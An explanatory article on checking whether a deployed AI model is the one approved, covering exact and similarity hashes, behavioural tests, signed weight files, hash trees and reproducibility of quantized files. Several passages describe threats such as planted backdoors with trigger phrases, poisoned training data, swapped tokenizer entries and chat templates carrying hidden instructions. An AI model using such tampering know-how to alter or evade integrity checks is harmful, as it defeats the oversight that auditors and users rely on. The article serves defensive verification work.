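# Hashing AI models to verify their integrity: exact hashes, locality-sensitive hashes and functional tests

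## What exact hashes, locality-sensitive hashes and functional tests each check

A hash function turns a file or other data into a short code called a digest. Engineers have long compared digests to check that a download or backup arrived intact. The same method works on AI models because a trained model is stored as a large file of numbers. Someone computes the digest of a trusted copy, called the reference model, and later compares it with the digest of the copy in use. But developers and providers keep changing their models for good reasons, and a check that reacts to every change cannot tell an approved improvement from sabotage. Some checks therefore use hashes that tolerate small differences, and others test the model's behavior instead of its stored numbers.

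Suppose an auditor approved a model last month for answering patients' questions at a clinic, and now wants to know whether the model running today is the same. "The same" is ambiguous. The auditor may want to know:

- whether the bytes are the same, down to the last bit;
- whether the weights, or the computations the model performs with them, are nearly the same;
- whether the behaviour still meets the requirement that earned the approval.

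A model's bytes, weights and behaviour do not always change together. If the provider saves the model again in a different file format, the bytes change but the weights do not, and the behaviour may not change either. If the provider rounds every weight to fewer bits to save memory (quantization), almost all the bytes change but the weights change only slightly, and the effect on behaviour has to be tested. If the provider leaves the model file alone but rewrites the standing instructions that precede every patient's question, the bytes and weights stay the same, but the behaviour may be quite different.

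A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function and passes the results on. Training sets the weights, which together with the architecture (the plan of the layers and their connections) determine what the network computes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while it processes an input. A checkpoint is easier to hash than activations because the weights stay fixed while activations change with each input. Even on the same input, two machines running the same model correctly may round a sum differently and so produce slightly different activations.

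### Exact hashes

An exact hash is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest. The same file always gives the same digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies SHA-256 and states that any change to the input will, with very high probability, produce a different digest.

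That probability cannot be exactly one. There are far more possible checkpoints than there are 256-bit codes, so some different checkpoints must share a digest. The security of the check rests on nobody being able to find them. NIST's *Hash Functions*, an overview page of the approved algorithms, separates two ways of looking. A function has collision resistance if nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. It has second-preimage resistance if nobody can feasibly take one given input and find a different input that shares its digest. A second preimage is itself a collision, so collision resistance is the stronger demand. (The overview adds preimage resistance, the difficulty of finding any input that produces a given digest, and Rogaway and Shrimpton (2004), in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, split the three ideas into seven formal definitions and worked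 out which of them imply which.)

The hash property an auditor needs depends on who made the file. If an honest developer trained the model, an outsider who wants to substitute another one has to match a digest that is already fixed, and second-preimage resistance is enough to stop that. If the provider under audit may be dishonest, the auditor needs collision resistance, because the provider can prepare two models in advance, one to show and one to run, and adjust both until their digests match. A checkpoint leaves plenty of room for such adjustment, since the last bits of billions of weights can usually vary without visible effect.

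SHA-256 has a wide security margin against both collision and second-preimage attacks. NIST measures this strength in bits, where n bits means an attack takes roughly 2^n steps. SHA-256 has 128 bits of collision resistance, half the length of its digest, because an attacker who computes 2^128 digests has about 2^255 pairs to compare, each with a one in 2^256 chance of matching. Its second-preimage resistance is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A 16-gigabyte checkpoint has 250 million blocks, which reduces the strength by about 28 bits, to about 228. The older SHA-1 has less than 80 bits of collision resistance, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, so an auditor who distrusts the provider should not accept a SHA-1 digest.

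SHA-256 mixes its input so thoroughly that changing one bit alters about half of the digest. It cuts the input into 512-bit blocks, expands each block into 64 words of 32 bits, and feeds in one word per round over 64 rounds of rotating, combining and adding. The result of each block is the starting point for the next, so a change early in a checkpoint carries through to the end. *Strict Avalanche Criterion of SHA-256 and Sub-Function-Removed Variants* (2024) reports a test of this mixing on a million random single blocks, in which each of the 512 input bits was flipped in turn to see which of the 256 output bits changed. Up to round 21, some input bits never affected certain output bits. By round 23, every input bit had close to an even chance of flipping any given output bit, and after round 64 the average chance was 49.99997%.

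The paper also concludes that SHA-256 does not strictly meet the criterion, because the most extreme combinations of input and output bit were at 49.77% and 50.21% instead of 50%. These deviations look harmless, because there are 131,072 such combinations, and if that many fair coins were each tossed a million times, the most extreme results would be about as far from 50%.

When a checkpoint changes, each bit of its SHA-256 digest has about an even chance of changing too. A checkpoint with one altered bit and a completely different model therefore both have digests that differ from the reference in about 128 of the 256 bits. Comparing two digests shows only whether they are equal, because the distance between them doesn't reflect the size of the change.

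When the digests match, the auditor can conclude, for all practical purposes, that the file has the same bytes as the one approved last month. The match does not show that the approved model was any good or that the service answering patients has loaded this file, and it does not cover the software and instructions around the model. The auditor also needs a trustworthy copy of the reference digest, which model signing is meant to provide.

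A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not what changed or why. The provider may have edited descriptive text in the file's header, converted the weights to another number format, or trained the model further on new medical guidelines. Or an intruder may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off.

### Locality-sensitive hashes

Measuring the size of a change requires a digest that changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. *Approximate Matching* (Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues, 2014), a NIST guide to such techniques, describes this approach as a generalisation of exact hashing in which a comparison gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The guide uses the broad term "similarity digest". A locality-sensitive hash (LSH) is a narrower category because it comes with a guarantee about probabilities.

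The guarantee belongs to a family of hash functions from which someone draws one at random. In the definition that Andoni and Indyk (2008), in *Near-Optimal Hashing Algorithms for Approximate Nearest Neighbor in High Dimensions*, give, a family is (r, cr, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if, for any two inputs x and y and a randomly drawn function h:

- when x and y lie within distance r of each other, h(x) = h(y) with probability at least p₁;
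- when x and y lie at distance cr or more, h(x) = h(y) with probability at most p₂.

Here c is greater than 1, and the family is useful only if p₁ is greater than p₂. The definition sets no bound on the probability that two inputs have the same hash when the distance between them is between r and cr.

The simplest example uses strings of bits, with distance measured by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Each hash function in the family returns the bit at one position. Two 100-bit strings that differ in 5 places agree at a random position with probability 0.95, and two that differ in 40 places agree with probability 0.60, so the family is (5, 40, 0.95, 0.60)-sensitive.

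A gap between 0.95 and 0.60 is too small to decide anything by a single draw. Andoni and Indyk widen it in two steps. They first join k independently drawn functions into one longer code, which matches only if all k parts match. If a single function matches with probability p, the code matches with probability p^k. They then make L such codes and count the two inputs as a match if at least one of the L codes agrees. All L codes fail with probability (1 − p^k)^L, so the overall probability of a match is

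1 − (1 − p^k)^L.

With k = 10 and L = 5, the close pair (p = 0.95) has p^10 ≈ 0.599. All five codes fail with probability 0.401^5 ≈ 0.01, so the pair matches with probability of about 0.99. For the distant pair (p = 0.60), p^10 is about 0.006 and the match probability is about 0.03, so the gap between the two pairs is much wider than the gap in p. Raising k to 20 lowers the distant pair's match probability to about 0.0002, but it also lowers the close pair's to 0.89. Bringing the close pair back to 0.99 takes about ten codes instead of five.

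An LSH is designed to overlook small differences, so an integrity check that uses one can miss a one-bit change that an exact hash would catch every time. Two strings that differ in a single bit have p = 0.99, and by the same arithmetic, with k = 10 and L = 5, they fail to match about eight times in a million.

Computer scientists developed LSH for search, where overlooking small differences does little damage. Andoni and Indyk's search algorithm uses the hash only to pick out candidates, then computes the true distance to each and discards those that are too far away. An auditor who holds only last month's digest, and not last month's weights, cannot compute that distance. The definition of LSH also assumes that the two inputs are fixed before the hash function is drawn at random. An attacker who knows which positions the hash reads can make every change elsewhere, and the probabilities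 p₁ and p₂ then no longer apply. Breitinger and colleagues therefore want every similarity-matching algorithm to come with a statement of whether it has any defence against such manipulation.

Weights and activations are lists of numbers rather than strings of bits. The best-known family of locality-sensitive hashes for such lists is SimHash, which Charikar introduced in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002). SimHash treats the list as a vector u and uses a random vector r of the same length, with each entry drawn from a normal distribution. It multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products to get the projection r·u. The hash is 1 if this sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Repeating this with 256 random vectors gives a 256-bit digest. Two digests can be compared only if they were computed with the same 256 random vectors.

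If θ is the angle between two vectors, a given bit of their digests differs with probability θ/π. The bit records which side of the plane perpendicular to r a vector falls on, so two vectors get different bits only if the plane passes between them. Within the flat sheet that contains both vectors, the plane appears as a line through the origin at a random angle. Such a line can turn through π radians (180 degrees), and it lies between the vectors for exactly θ of those radians.

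If today's weights point 10 degrees away from the reference weights, each bit of the auditor's 256-bit digest differs with probability 10/180, or about 0.056. The auditor should therefore expect a Hamming distance of 256 × 0.056 ≈ 14 bits, give or take about 4. Two unrelated vectors at a right angle would differ in about 128 bits. The digest can miss small changes. At an angle of 1 degree, which corresponds to moving the weights sideways by about 1.7% of their overall length, the expected distance is 1.4 bits, and the two digests are identical about one time in four. SimHash also does not detect changes in the vector's length, since doubling every number in the vector leaves every sign, and so the whole digest, unchanged.

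The result of a similarity hash also depends on what is hashed. Some similarity hashes work on the raw bytes of a file, and Breitinger and colleagues point out that these methods assume that similar things have similar bytes, which is not always true. For example, quantizing 16-bit weights to 8 bits changes the byte sequence almost completely, so a bytewise hash would find the two files unrelated, while SimHash applied to the weights as numbers would show that the two vectors are close.

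### Functional tests

Unlike both kinds of hash, a functional test involves querying the model. It checks the model's outputs on chosen inputs and doesn't require access to the stored weights, so even an auditor who can only send queries to a service over the internet can use it.

Functional tests can have two aims. An identity test checks whether a system is the same model as the reference. An auditor might save the reference model's answers to a set of questions, then send the system the same questions a month later and compare the answers. An acceptance test checks whether a system meets a stated requirement, whichever model it is. One such requirement might be that the system refers a patient with chest pain to emergency care in at least 99 of 100 test cases.

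It is easy to run an identity test or an acceptance test and draw a conclusion that only the other supports. If the provider replaces the clinic's model with a better one, the new model should fail the identity test but may well pass the acceptance test. If the model is unchanged but new guidelines have raised the requirement beyond what it meets, it passes the identity test and fails the acceptance test. The auditor should then withdraw the approval, even though the model is demonstrably the one approved. An identity test substitutes for a hash when no hash is available. An acceptance test checks the behaviour directly, but only as far as someone has written down the requirement and found inputs that exercise it.

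The usefulness of a functional test depends largely on how its inputs are designed. If a model misbehaves on one input in a thousand, a test of 300 randomly chosen inputs has only a 26% chance of including a bad one, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 inputs. If the misbehaviour depends on a trigger phrase that no ordinary question contains, random testing will almost never find it, however long it runs. An exact hash would show that the checkpoint has been altered if the auditor had the file.

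### False alarms and missed changes

Any of these checks can raise a false alarm, rejecting a system when nothing the auditor cares about has changed, or miss a change that the auditor does care about. Which results count as errors depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the question is whether a file's bytes have changed, SHA-256 raises no false alarms and, in practice, misses no changes. It is less reliable for detecting changes in behaviour, because it raises a false alarm whenever a harmless re-save alters the bytes, and it misses changes to instructions stored outside the file.

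With a similarity hash, the auditor must also choose a threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a pass. Suppose the provider's routine conversions rotate the model's weight vector by 5 degrees and a certain kind of tampering rotates it by 10. With a 256-bit SimHash, the expected distances are about 7 and 14 bits, and the actual distances vary randomly around those values. If the threshold is 10 bits, about 10% of the routine conversions fail and about 15% of the tampered models pass. At 7 bits, 42% of the conversions fail and only 2.5% of the tampered models pass. At 14 bits, only 0.6% of the conversions fail, but 55% of the tampered models pass.

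Oliver, Cheng and Chen (2013), in *TLSH*, measured the same trade on real files. TLSH is a bytewise similarity hash that they built at the security company Trend Micro. It counts patterns of three bytes within a sliding window of five, sorts the counts into 128 buckets and records for each bucket which quarter of the ranking it falls into. They compared 8,766 pairs of files that they knew to be similar and 55,822 pairs that they knew to be different. Their paper is about finding similar files, so its "false positives" are different files that pass as similar. For an integrity check those are the missed changes, and the similar pairs that TLSH failed to recognise are the false alarms:

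| Pass if the TLSH distance is below | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67.8% | 0.002% |
| 50 | 34.7% | 0.52% |
| 70 | 16.4% | 1.84% |
| 100 | 5.5% | 6.43% |
| 150 | 1.9% | 24.33% |

The files were malware, web page fragments and texts, so the percentages do not carry over to AI models. An auditor should also expect worse results, because the "different" files in this collection were entirely different files, not slightly altered copies. Checkpoints are very long files, and Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that very similar long files, with perhaps one byte changed, can have the same TLSH digest. They added a one-byte checksum to TLSH to make such collisions rarer.

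A longer digest lowers both error rates if tampering turns the weights farther than routine conversions do. In the example of 5 degrees for conversions and 10 for tampering, using 1,024 bits of SimHash instead of 256, with a limit of 40 differing bits, reduces both error rates to around 1%. If a harmful edit turns the weights by 5 degrees or less, no threshold separates it from the conversions, however many bits the digest has.

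There is little reason to expect harmful changes to be large. Most of the "similar" pairs in the TLSH collection came from texts that the researchers had altered themselves, and in ten of the fourteen alterations they replaced one word with another throughout the text. That edit is trivial when the goal is to find related documents, but it might be the only one that matters in a contract or a prescription. Breitinger and colleagues reach the same conclusion about software. They consider similarity matching useful for spotting relatives of known bad files but much less useful for approving good ones, since a backdoored copy of an ssh server, the program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely, would approximately match the genuine server.

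## Signed weight files

Hashing works best for checking a download of files that should never change after release, because every mismatch is then worth investigating. Suppose the clinic runs a publicly released model on its own computers instead of using a provider's service. Its engineers need a trustworthy reference digest to compare with the digest of their download. A digest posted on the download page gives little protection against tampering, because an intruder who can replace the file there can probably replace the digest too.

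A digital signature lets users detect when an intruder has replaced both a weight file and its digest. The developer signs the original digest with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Without the private key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the new digest.

In April 2025 Google announced the first stable version of a library that signs AI models in this way. It developed the library with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The library builds on Sigstore, a set of open-source tools for signing software. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard that other tools can adopt.

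### How model signing works

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of a later version of the library, describes the process from the developer's folder to the user's check:

1. The developer runs the library on the folder that holds the model, and the library computes a digest of each file.
2. The library lists each file's path and digest in a manifest.
3. The library signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they are.
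4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. (Developers who sign with their own long-term keys can do without this step.)
5. The user's copy of the library checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the listed digests.

A single signature covers the whole manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that if each file were signed separately, users could mix files from different releases, and every signature would still be valid even though the developer never meant those files to work together. Red Hat also demonstrates the check on Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. The signed model passes verification at first, then fails after its configuration file is deleted. Comparing only the weight files would not have detected the deletion, because the weights had not changed.

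Developers who sign with private keys have to store them safely and replace them if they are stolen. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the developer, or the automated system that trains the model, logs in with an existing account. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the signature to that account and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The log entry lets users confirm the signature long after the certificate has expired.

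To verify a signed model, the user has to specify whose signature to expect. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, gives users a command that names an IBM email address and the login service that authenticates it. Without those details, a tampered model that an attacker had signed with another account would pass the check.

The log is append-only, so nobody can remove an entry later. It guards against an employee secretly signing a model in the company's name, because the signature leaves a public record. Google's claim that the log makes it impossible to show different users different models seems too strong, because a developer could sign two versions and send them to different people. The log would contain both signatures, but somebody would have to notice them. Sigstore advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

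### Checking part of a file with a hash tree

A manifest shows which file has changed, but a single weight file may hold many gigabytes. SHA-256 works through a file in order, so checking any part of it means hashing all of it. A Merkle tree, also called a hash tree, avoids this by hashing the file in blocks and then hashing the digests together in pairs. For a file of four blocks, B₁ to B₄, the tree looks like this:

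| Level | Digests |
|---|---|
| Blocks | h₁ = H(B₁), h₂ = H(B₂), h₃ = H(B₃), h₄ = H(B₄) |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(h₁ \| h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ \| h₄) |
| Root | H(h₁₂ \| h₃₄) |

H is an ordinary cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, and the vertical bar joins two digests end to end. Building the tree takes seven hashes. The developer needs to sign only the root, because a change in any block changes every digest above it.

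Suppose a user wants to check only B₃. The user needs two digests from the developer's tree, h₄ and h₁₂, and computes three:

1. h₃, from the block itself;
2. h₃₄, from h₃ and h₄;
3. the root, from h₁₂ and h₃₄.

If the result equals the signed root, B₃ is genuine. The user does not have to read the other three blocks or trust the source of h₄ and h₁₂, since a false value for either would produce a different root.

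Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, explains that when a tree combines digests in pairs, checking one block takes one neighbouring digest per level, so the work grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks. A 16-gigabyte checkpoint cut into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about two million blocks and 21 levels above them. With SHA-256, the neighbouring digests for one block total 672 bytes.

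A hash tree can also locate a change. If someone alters B₄, the user's root differs from the signed one. When the user compares the next level down, h₁₂ matches, so B₁ and B₂ are unchanged, but h₃₄ differs. One level further, h₃ matches and h₄ differs, so the change is in B₄. This works only if the developer has published the whole tree, because the root alone doesn't show where the change is.

### Hashing weights as they load

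A check at download does not protect against an insider who alters the stored file later. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, mention an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and argue that users should ideally check a model before every use. This can be slow. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor (CPU), depending on the hash function. Some systems also load weights from storage straight into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, so checking them on the CPU would mean also moving them through the CPU's memory.

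Sentry, Gan and Ghodsi's system, hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive there. A GPU runs thousands of small computations, called threads, at once. This suits a Merkle tree, whose blocks can be hashed independently. Each thread hashes a block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine the digests in pairs until only the root is left.

The layers of a loaded model are usually scattered across GPU memory, and Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to handle this. Copying all the layers into one continuous stretch is simple but doubles the memory needed. Building a separate tree for each layer avoids the copy but is usually slower. The in-place method leaves the layers where they are and gives the threads a lookup table of where each layer begins. It was the fastest in most tests, and for GPT2-XL, which occupies 8,623 megabytes, it needed 54 megabytes of extra memory.

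With the in-place method, Sentry ran 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing software on a CPU. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3, and would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The gain for SHA-256 was smaller, at most 30-fold on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. On a faster data-centre GPU, it reached 52-fold for GPT2-XL. Some of the improvement may come from the tree rather than the GPU, since the CPU software hashed each model from start to finish instead of sharing the work among the CPU's 64 cores.

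Signing the result adds little time. Signing a single digest of the whole model took about 9 milliseconds. Signing a separate digest for every layer took up to 38 milliseconds, for an image-recognition model with 932 layers. If a developer fine-tunes (trains further) only some of the layers, an auditor can use the per-layer digests to confirm that the others still match the reference model, which is not possible with a single digest.

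These measurements only cover models with up to 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs. Gan and Ghodsi assume that attackers tamper with the model before it reaches GPU memory. If someone changes the weights after the check, Sentry will not detect it until the next check.

### Duplicate checkpoints in Pythia-2.8B

Hashes can also expose mistakes that involve no attacker. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied how the internal workings of language models develop during training, using Pythia, a family of models that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints from many stages of training. Before using any checkpoint, Xun hashed its weights and required all the digests from one model to be different. Training keeps changing the weights, so matching digests from different steps would indicate a mistake.

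The 2.8-billion-weight model failed this test because files that EleutherAI had labelled as different checkpoints were byte-for-byte copies of one another. Xun excluded them before collecting any results from them and used a sound version of the model instead.

Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the copies in more detail. EleutherAI had trained each model twice on a large text collection called the Pile, once as is and once with duplicate texts removed. In the latest release of the standard 2.8B model, the single-file versions held the same weights at every checkpoint. These were nearly the weights of the finished deduplicated model, at an angle of less than about 8 degrees, whereas the standard and deduplicated models in an earlier, sound release were about 63 degrees apart. Each version split into several files was instead a copy of the deduplicated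 model at the same training step.

Xun's rule alone would not have caught the split files, because they do differ from one step to the next. Finding that error requires comparing the digests of the standard model with those of the deduplicated model.

Ordinary checks miss both errors. Every checkpoint of a model has the same number of weights, so the files are the same size, and a copied checkpoint loads and runs normally. A researcher who used the single-file versions would have concluded that the model did not change during training. Signing would not have exposed the errors either. If EleutherAI had signed the faulty files, every signature would have been valid, because users would have received exactly what EleutherAI released. Xun found the error by comparing the files with one another, using a fact that holds for any real series of checkpoints.

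Li had started out suspecting that EleutherAI had trained the "deduplicated" 2.8B model on the standard text by mistake. To test this, Li repeated part of the training on both versions of the text. The standard text consistently gave weights slightly closer to the published ones. With a smaller Pythia model, which nobody suspected of being mislabelled, the deduplicated text gave closer weights, as expected. Li calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". If the suspicion is right, the model's files are intact but mislabelled, which no hash of the files could reveal.

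### Limits of a valid signature

A valid signature shows that the files come from whoever controls the signing key or account, not that the model is safe. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the developer's training systems. If an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data, the developer may unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and every user's check will succeed. Signatures on old releases also stay valid, so an attacker can offer users an outdated model with a known flaw. Maruseac and colleagues hope to add the model's version, among other details, to the format.

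Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security, proposed extending the hash tree to the training itself. The developer would record the training data's digests, the order in which training used the data and a series of checkpoints, and then sign the root. An auditor could rerun some of the stretches between checkpoints and see whether the results match. However, a small sample can easily miss falsified stretches. In Berghoff's example, the developer has falsified 5 of 2,500 stretches, and an auditor who reruns 50 at random has a 90% chance of missing all 5. By the same reasoning, the auditor would have to rerun about 45% of the training to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

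The rerun also has to reproduce the weights exactly, and Li never managed this with Pythia. Li had at most 16 GPUs, while the original training used 64, and the weights probably differed because the smaller setup added numbers in a different order and so rounded them differently. The closest attempt at the 2.8B model was only about 0.2 degrees from the published weights, but their exact hashes would not match. Berghoff points out that even a perfect rerun would show only that the developer used the stated data, not that the data were free of manipulation.

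A signature also covers only the files in the manifest, and weights are not the only files that affect behaviour. A tokenizer converts text into the numbered pieces that a language model processes. If someone swaps two of its entries, the model reads one word as another although its weights are unchanged. A chat template wraps each user's message in extra text that marks who is speaking, and can carry hidden instructions. Some formats also store the computation graph, the list of operations the model performs, where an attacker can build a backdoor. The OpenSSF format can cover all such files, but the developer has to include them. Sentry's model digests cover only the weights.

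The serving code, which feeds requests to the model and returns its answers, often sits outside the model's folder, so the operator needs to sign and check that code separately. Users can also tell the library to skip certain files. IBM's command skips two items that belong to the version-control system Git, which is harmless, but skipping a tokenizer would be harmful.

Google warns that some model file formats let an attacker hide code that runs when the file is opened, so users need to verify the signature before they load the model. Sentry checks the weights after loading, which may be too late to stop such code. A check at download cannot detect later changes on disk or in memory, so Google recommends verifying a model again before each use, including when it goes into an application and when another team trains it further. To show a remote user which model it has loaded, a service needs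 attestation, a signed statement that usually relies on special hardware.

Harmless file conversions set off false alarms for signed models too. Pythia Paths, a set of notes on the Pythia models, reports that EleutherAI offers the last checkpoint of one 70-million-weight model under two names and says they are the same. The two copies' digests match in one file format but differ in another, perhaps because someone converted the file again or edited its descriptive text. Hashing the weights after loading, as Sentry does, should avoid such false alarms as long as the numbers, their precision and the order of the layers stay the same. It cannot help when the conversion changes the precision. For example, the clinic's engineers might quantize the signed model to fit it on a smaller GPU, and the developer's signature would then no longer apply to the file they run.

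## Quantized copies that cannot be traced to the signed weights

Many people who run open models on their own computers load a quantized copy instead of the weights that the developer signed, because the copy needs far less memory. Often a volunteer made and uploaded it. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compared quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, with the 16-bit original. One 3-bit version took up a quarter of the space, and its average score on five benchmarks was only slightly lower, at 68.1 compared with 69.5.

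Suppose the clinic's engineers download such a copy. They can check the developer's signature on the original weights, but the copy has a different digest, as any quantized copy would, whether or not someone had tampered with it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied whether an outsider can trace a quantized copy to the signed weights. They examined files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers.

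### What determines the bytes of a quantized file

Liu and Tsai treat the quantized file Q as the output of a transformation T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the set of full-precision weights, usually 16 bits each.
- θ is the recipe, which gives the number format for each tensor (a tensor is one array of weights, such as the matrix of a single layer).
- C is the calibration data, usually an "importance matrix" of statistics collected while the model processes sample text.
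- M covers the parts of the file that are not weights, such as the tokenizer and the chat template.
- E is the build environment: the version of the quantizing software, the compiler that built it, the processor and the settings for arithmetic.

A signature on the original weights covers only those weights, not quantized copies of them. A format label such as "Q4_K_M" adds little information, because it stands for a mix of formats, with some tensors at higher precision than others, and publishers adjust the mix.

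The environment matters because of how llama.cpp rounds. It quantizes weights in small blocks. In Q4_0, one of its simplest formats, 32 weights share a scale s, as Kurt explains. The software divides each weight by s and rounds the result to a whole number q between −8 and 7, which fits into 4 bits. When the model runs, the software multiplies q by s to approximate the original weight, w ≈ s × q. With a scale of 0.0200, a weight of 0.049 becomes 2.45, which rounds to 2 and comes back as 0.040. With a scale of 0.0195, the same weight becomes 2.51, which rounds to 3 and comes back as 0.0585. A small change in the scale can therefore also change some of the stored whole numbers.

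The newer "K-quant" formats arrange weights in super-blocks of 256, divided into smaller groups, and search for a good scale for each group. Leaving aside an offset that some formats add, the search tries to minimise the weighted rounding error

Σ aᵢ (wᵢ − s·qᵢ)²

where aᵢ is the importance of weight i. The software computes this error for several candidate scales and keeps the best one. Two candidates can come so close that a rounding difference in the last digit decides between them.

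That last digit depends on the compiler. A processor can calculate a × b + c in two steps and round after each, or in one fused step and round once. If a machine keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 in two steps, it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0.01. In one step, it gets 0.0088. Both methods are acceptable, and compilers differ in which one they use. *Reproducible floating-point results* (2025), a proposal to the C++ standards committee, includes a short program that prints 0.0999997, 0.0999999 or 0.1 depending on the compiler and its options.

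Liu and Tsai quantized a model of 1.5 billion weights on an arm64 Apple computer and an x86 Linux computer, using the same source file and the same release of llama.cpp. Repeated runs on the same machine produced identical bytes, but the two machines' files differed in three of the four formats tested. The files matched in Q8_0, which involves no scale search. The compiler on the Apple machine fuses multiplication and addition by default, while the x86 build did not. When Liu and Tsai turned fusing off, the files matched in all four formats.

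A proposed change to llama.cpp had already identified this cause and this fix. The same compiler default also broke the bit-exact output of a speech codec, according to *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, an issue report from 3GPP, which sets mobile-phone standards. The report suggests turning the default off.

### How many published files an outsider can rebuild

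Software distributors have long had a similar problem with compiled programs, since a signature on the source code does not show that the program came from it. They address it with reproducible builds, in which the publisher discloses the source and the build environment so that anyone can compile the program again and compare the bytes. In continuous tests that Liu and Tsai cite, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux distribution, were identical when rebuilt. Many of the remaining differences between builds of ordinary software are timestamps and file paths, which tools can strip out. The two machines' quantized files differed in the weights themselves, so stripping out descriptive text would not have made them match.

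Liu and Tsai defined the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of published files that an outsider can re-derive bit for bit. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose a representative file from each and checked whether an outsider could obtain the source weights and calibration data, and whether the publisher had recorded the software version and build environment. They also searched all 198 model cards, which are the publishers' descriptions of their repositories.

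None of the 198 repositories met all the conditions. Publishers stated the llama.cpp release on 19 cards and some of the build options on one, but none named the compiler, the processor or the setting for fused arithmetic. An outsider could obtain the other inputs, the source weights and calibration data, for 148 repositories, or for 111 if the repository itself had to contain the full-precision file.

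The file format partly explains this result. Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the GGUF specification, lists standard fields for details such as who quantized the model and the version of the quantization format. Liu and Tsai found no standard field for the build environment. The specification lets people add their own fields, so publishers could start recording the environment without waiting for a new version of the format.

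Liu and Tsai note that 0 out of 198 measures disclosure and does not mean that nobody could reproduce the files. A verifier can guess the environment, rebuild the file and check whether the digests match. A match found this way is as convincing as one found by following a record, because a wrong guess would not produce the right digest by luck. At least three of the 198 files can be rebuilt this way. For another 44, Liu and Tsai did not establish that the environment affects the bytes, because the files use formats without a scale search or formats they had not tested.

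They then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository held a 4-bit and an 8-bit version of a Qwen language model, which made eight target files. With only the information on the cards (the llama.cpp release, the published full-precision weights and importance matrix, and the standard recipe for the named format), they reproduced one of the eight. Two settings missing from the cards raised that to seven on x86 and five on arm64:

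- **The recipe for each tensor.** The publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard recipe does. An outsider can read the actual formats from the header of the quantized file.
- **Fused arithmetic.** The arm64 builds had to have it turned off. The x86 builds of the newer releases did not use it in the first place.

On arm64, two of the 8-bit files differed from the published ones in a single tensor, and only in blocks where every weight is zero. The scale of such a block is also zero, and the two kinds of processor handle 0 ÷ 0 differently, so they store different codes, which both decode to zero. An exact hash check would reject these files even though their weights decode to the same values as the published ones.

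Liu and Tsai could not reproduce one 4-bit file on either processor. Its publisher had used an older llama.cpp release that tailors the quantizing code to the machine that compiles it. They tried six builds, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

They also tried to recompute one of the importance matrices from the text its publisher had linked to. The new values differed from the published ones by a median of about 0.0055%, yet quantizing with them changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to be able to check a file therefore has to share the importance matrix itself, not just the text used to compute it.

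Evidence from outside the sample suggests that files can sometimes be rebuilt even when records are missing. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) rebuilt five files from the official library of Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, and matched every tensor, although the library's pages do not state the recipe. For one file, Patodiya first had to store 32 tensors at lower precision than the current version of llama.cpp would.

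Comparing a file against the wrong recipe can also lead to a false accusation. In an earlier version of the study, Patodiya compared these five files with calibrated copies from another distributor and reported them as defective conversions. The matching rebuilds showed that they were exact quantizations of the original weights, made without calibration data.

### When a mismatch no longer shows tampering

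Liu and Tsai describe this uncertainty with an ambiguity indicator, B. With the weights, recipe, calibration data and other components fixed, B = 0 if an honest person could produce only one distinct file across all the permitted environments, and B = 1 if they could produce more than one.

If a verifier follows the stated inputs and gets a different digest when B = 0, the published file is not the honest result of those inputs. When B = 1, the mismatch may mean that the publisher tampered with the file or only that they used a different computer. B depends on which settings the publisher discloses, because each one rules out some environments and may leave only one possible file.

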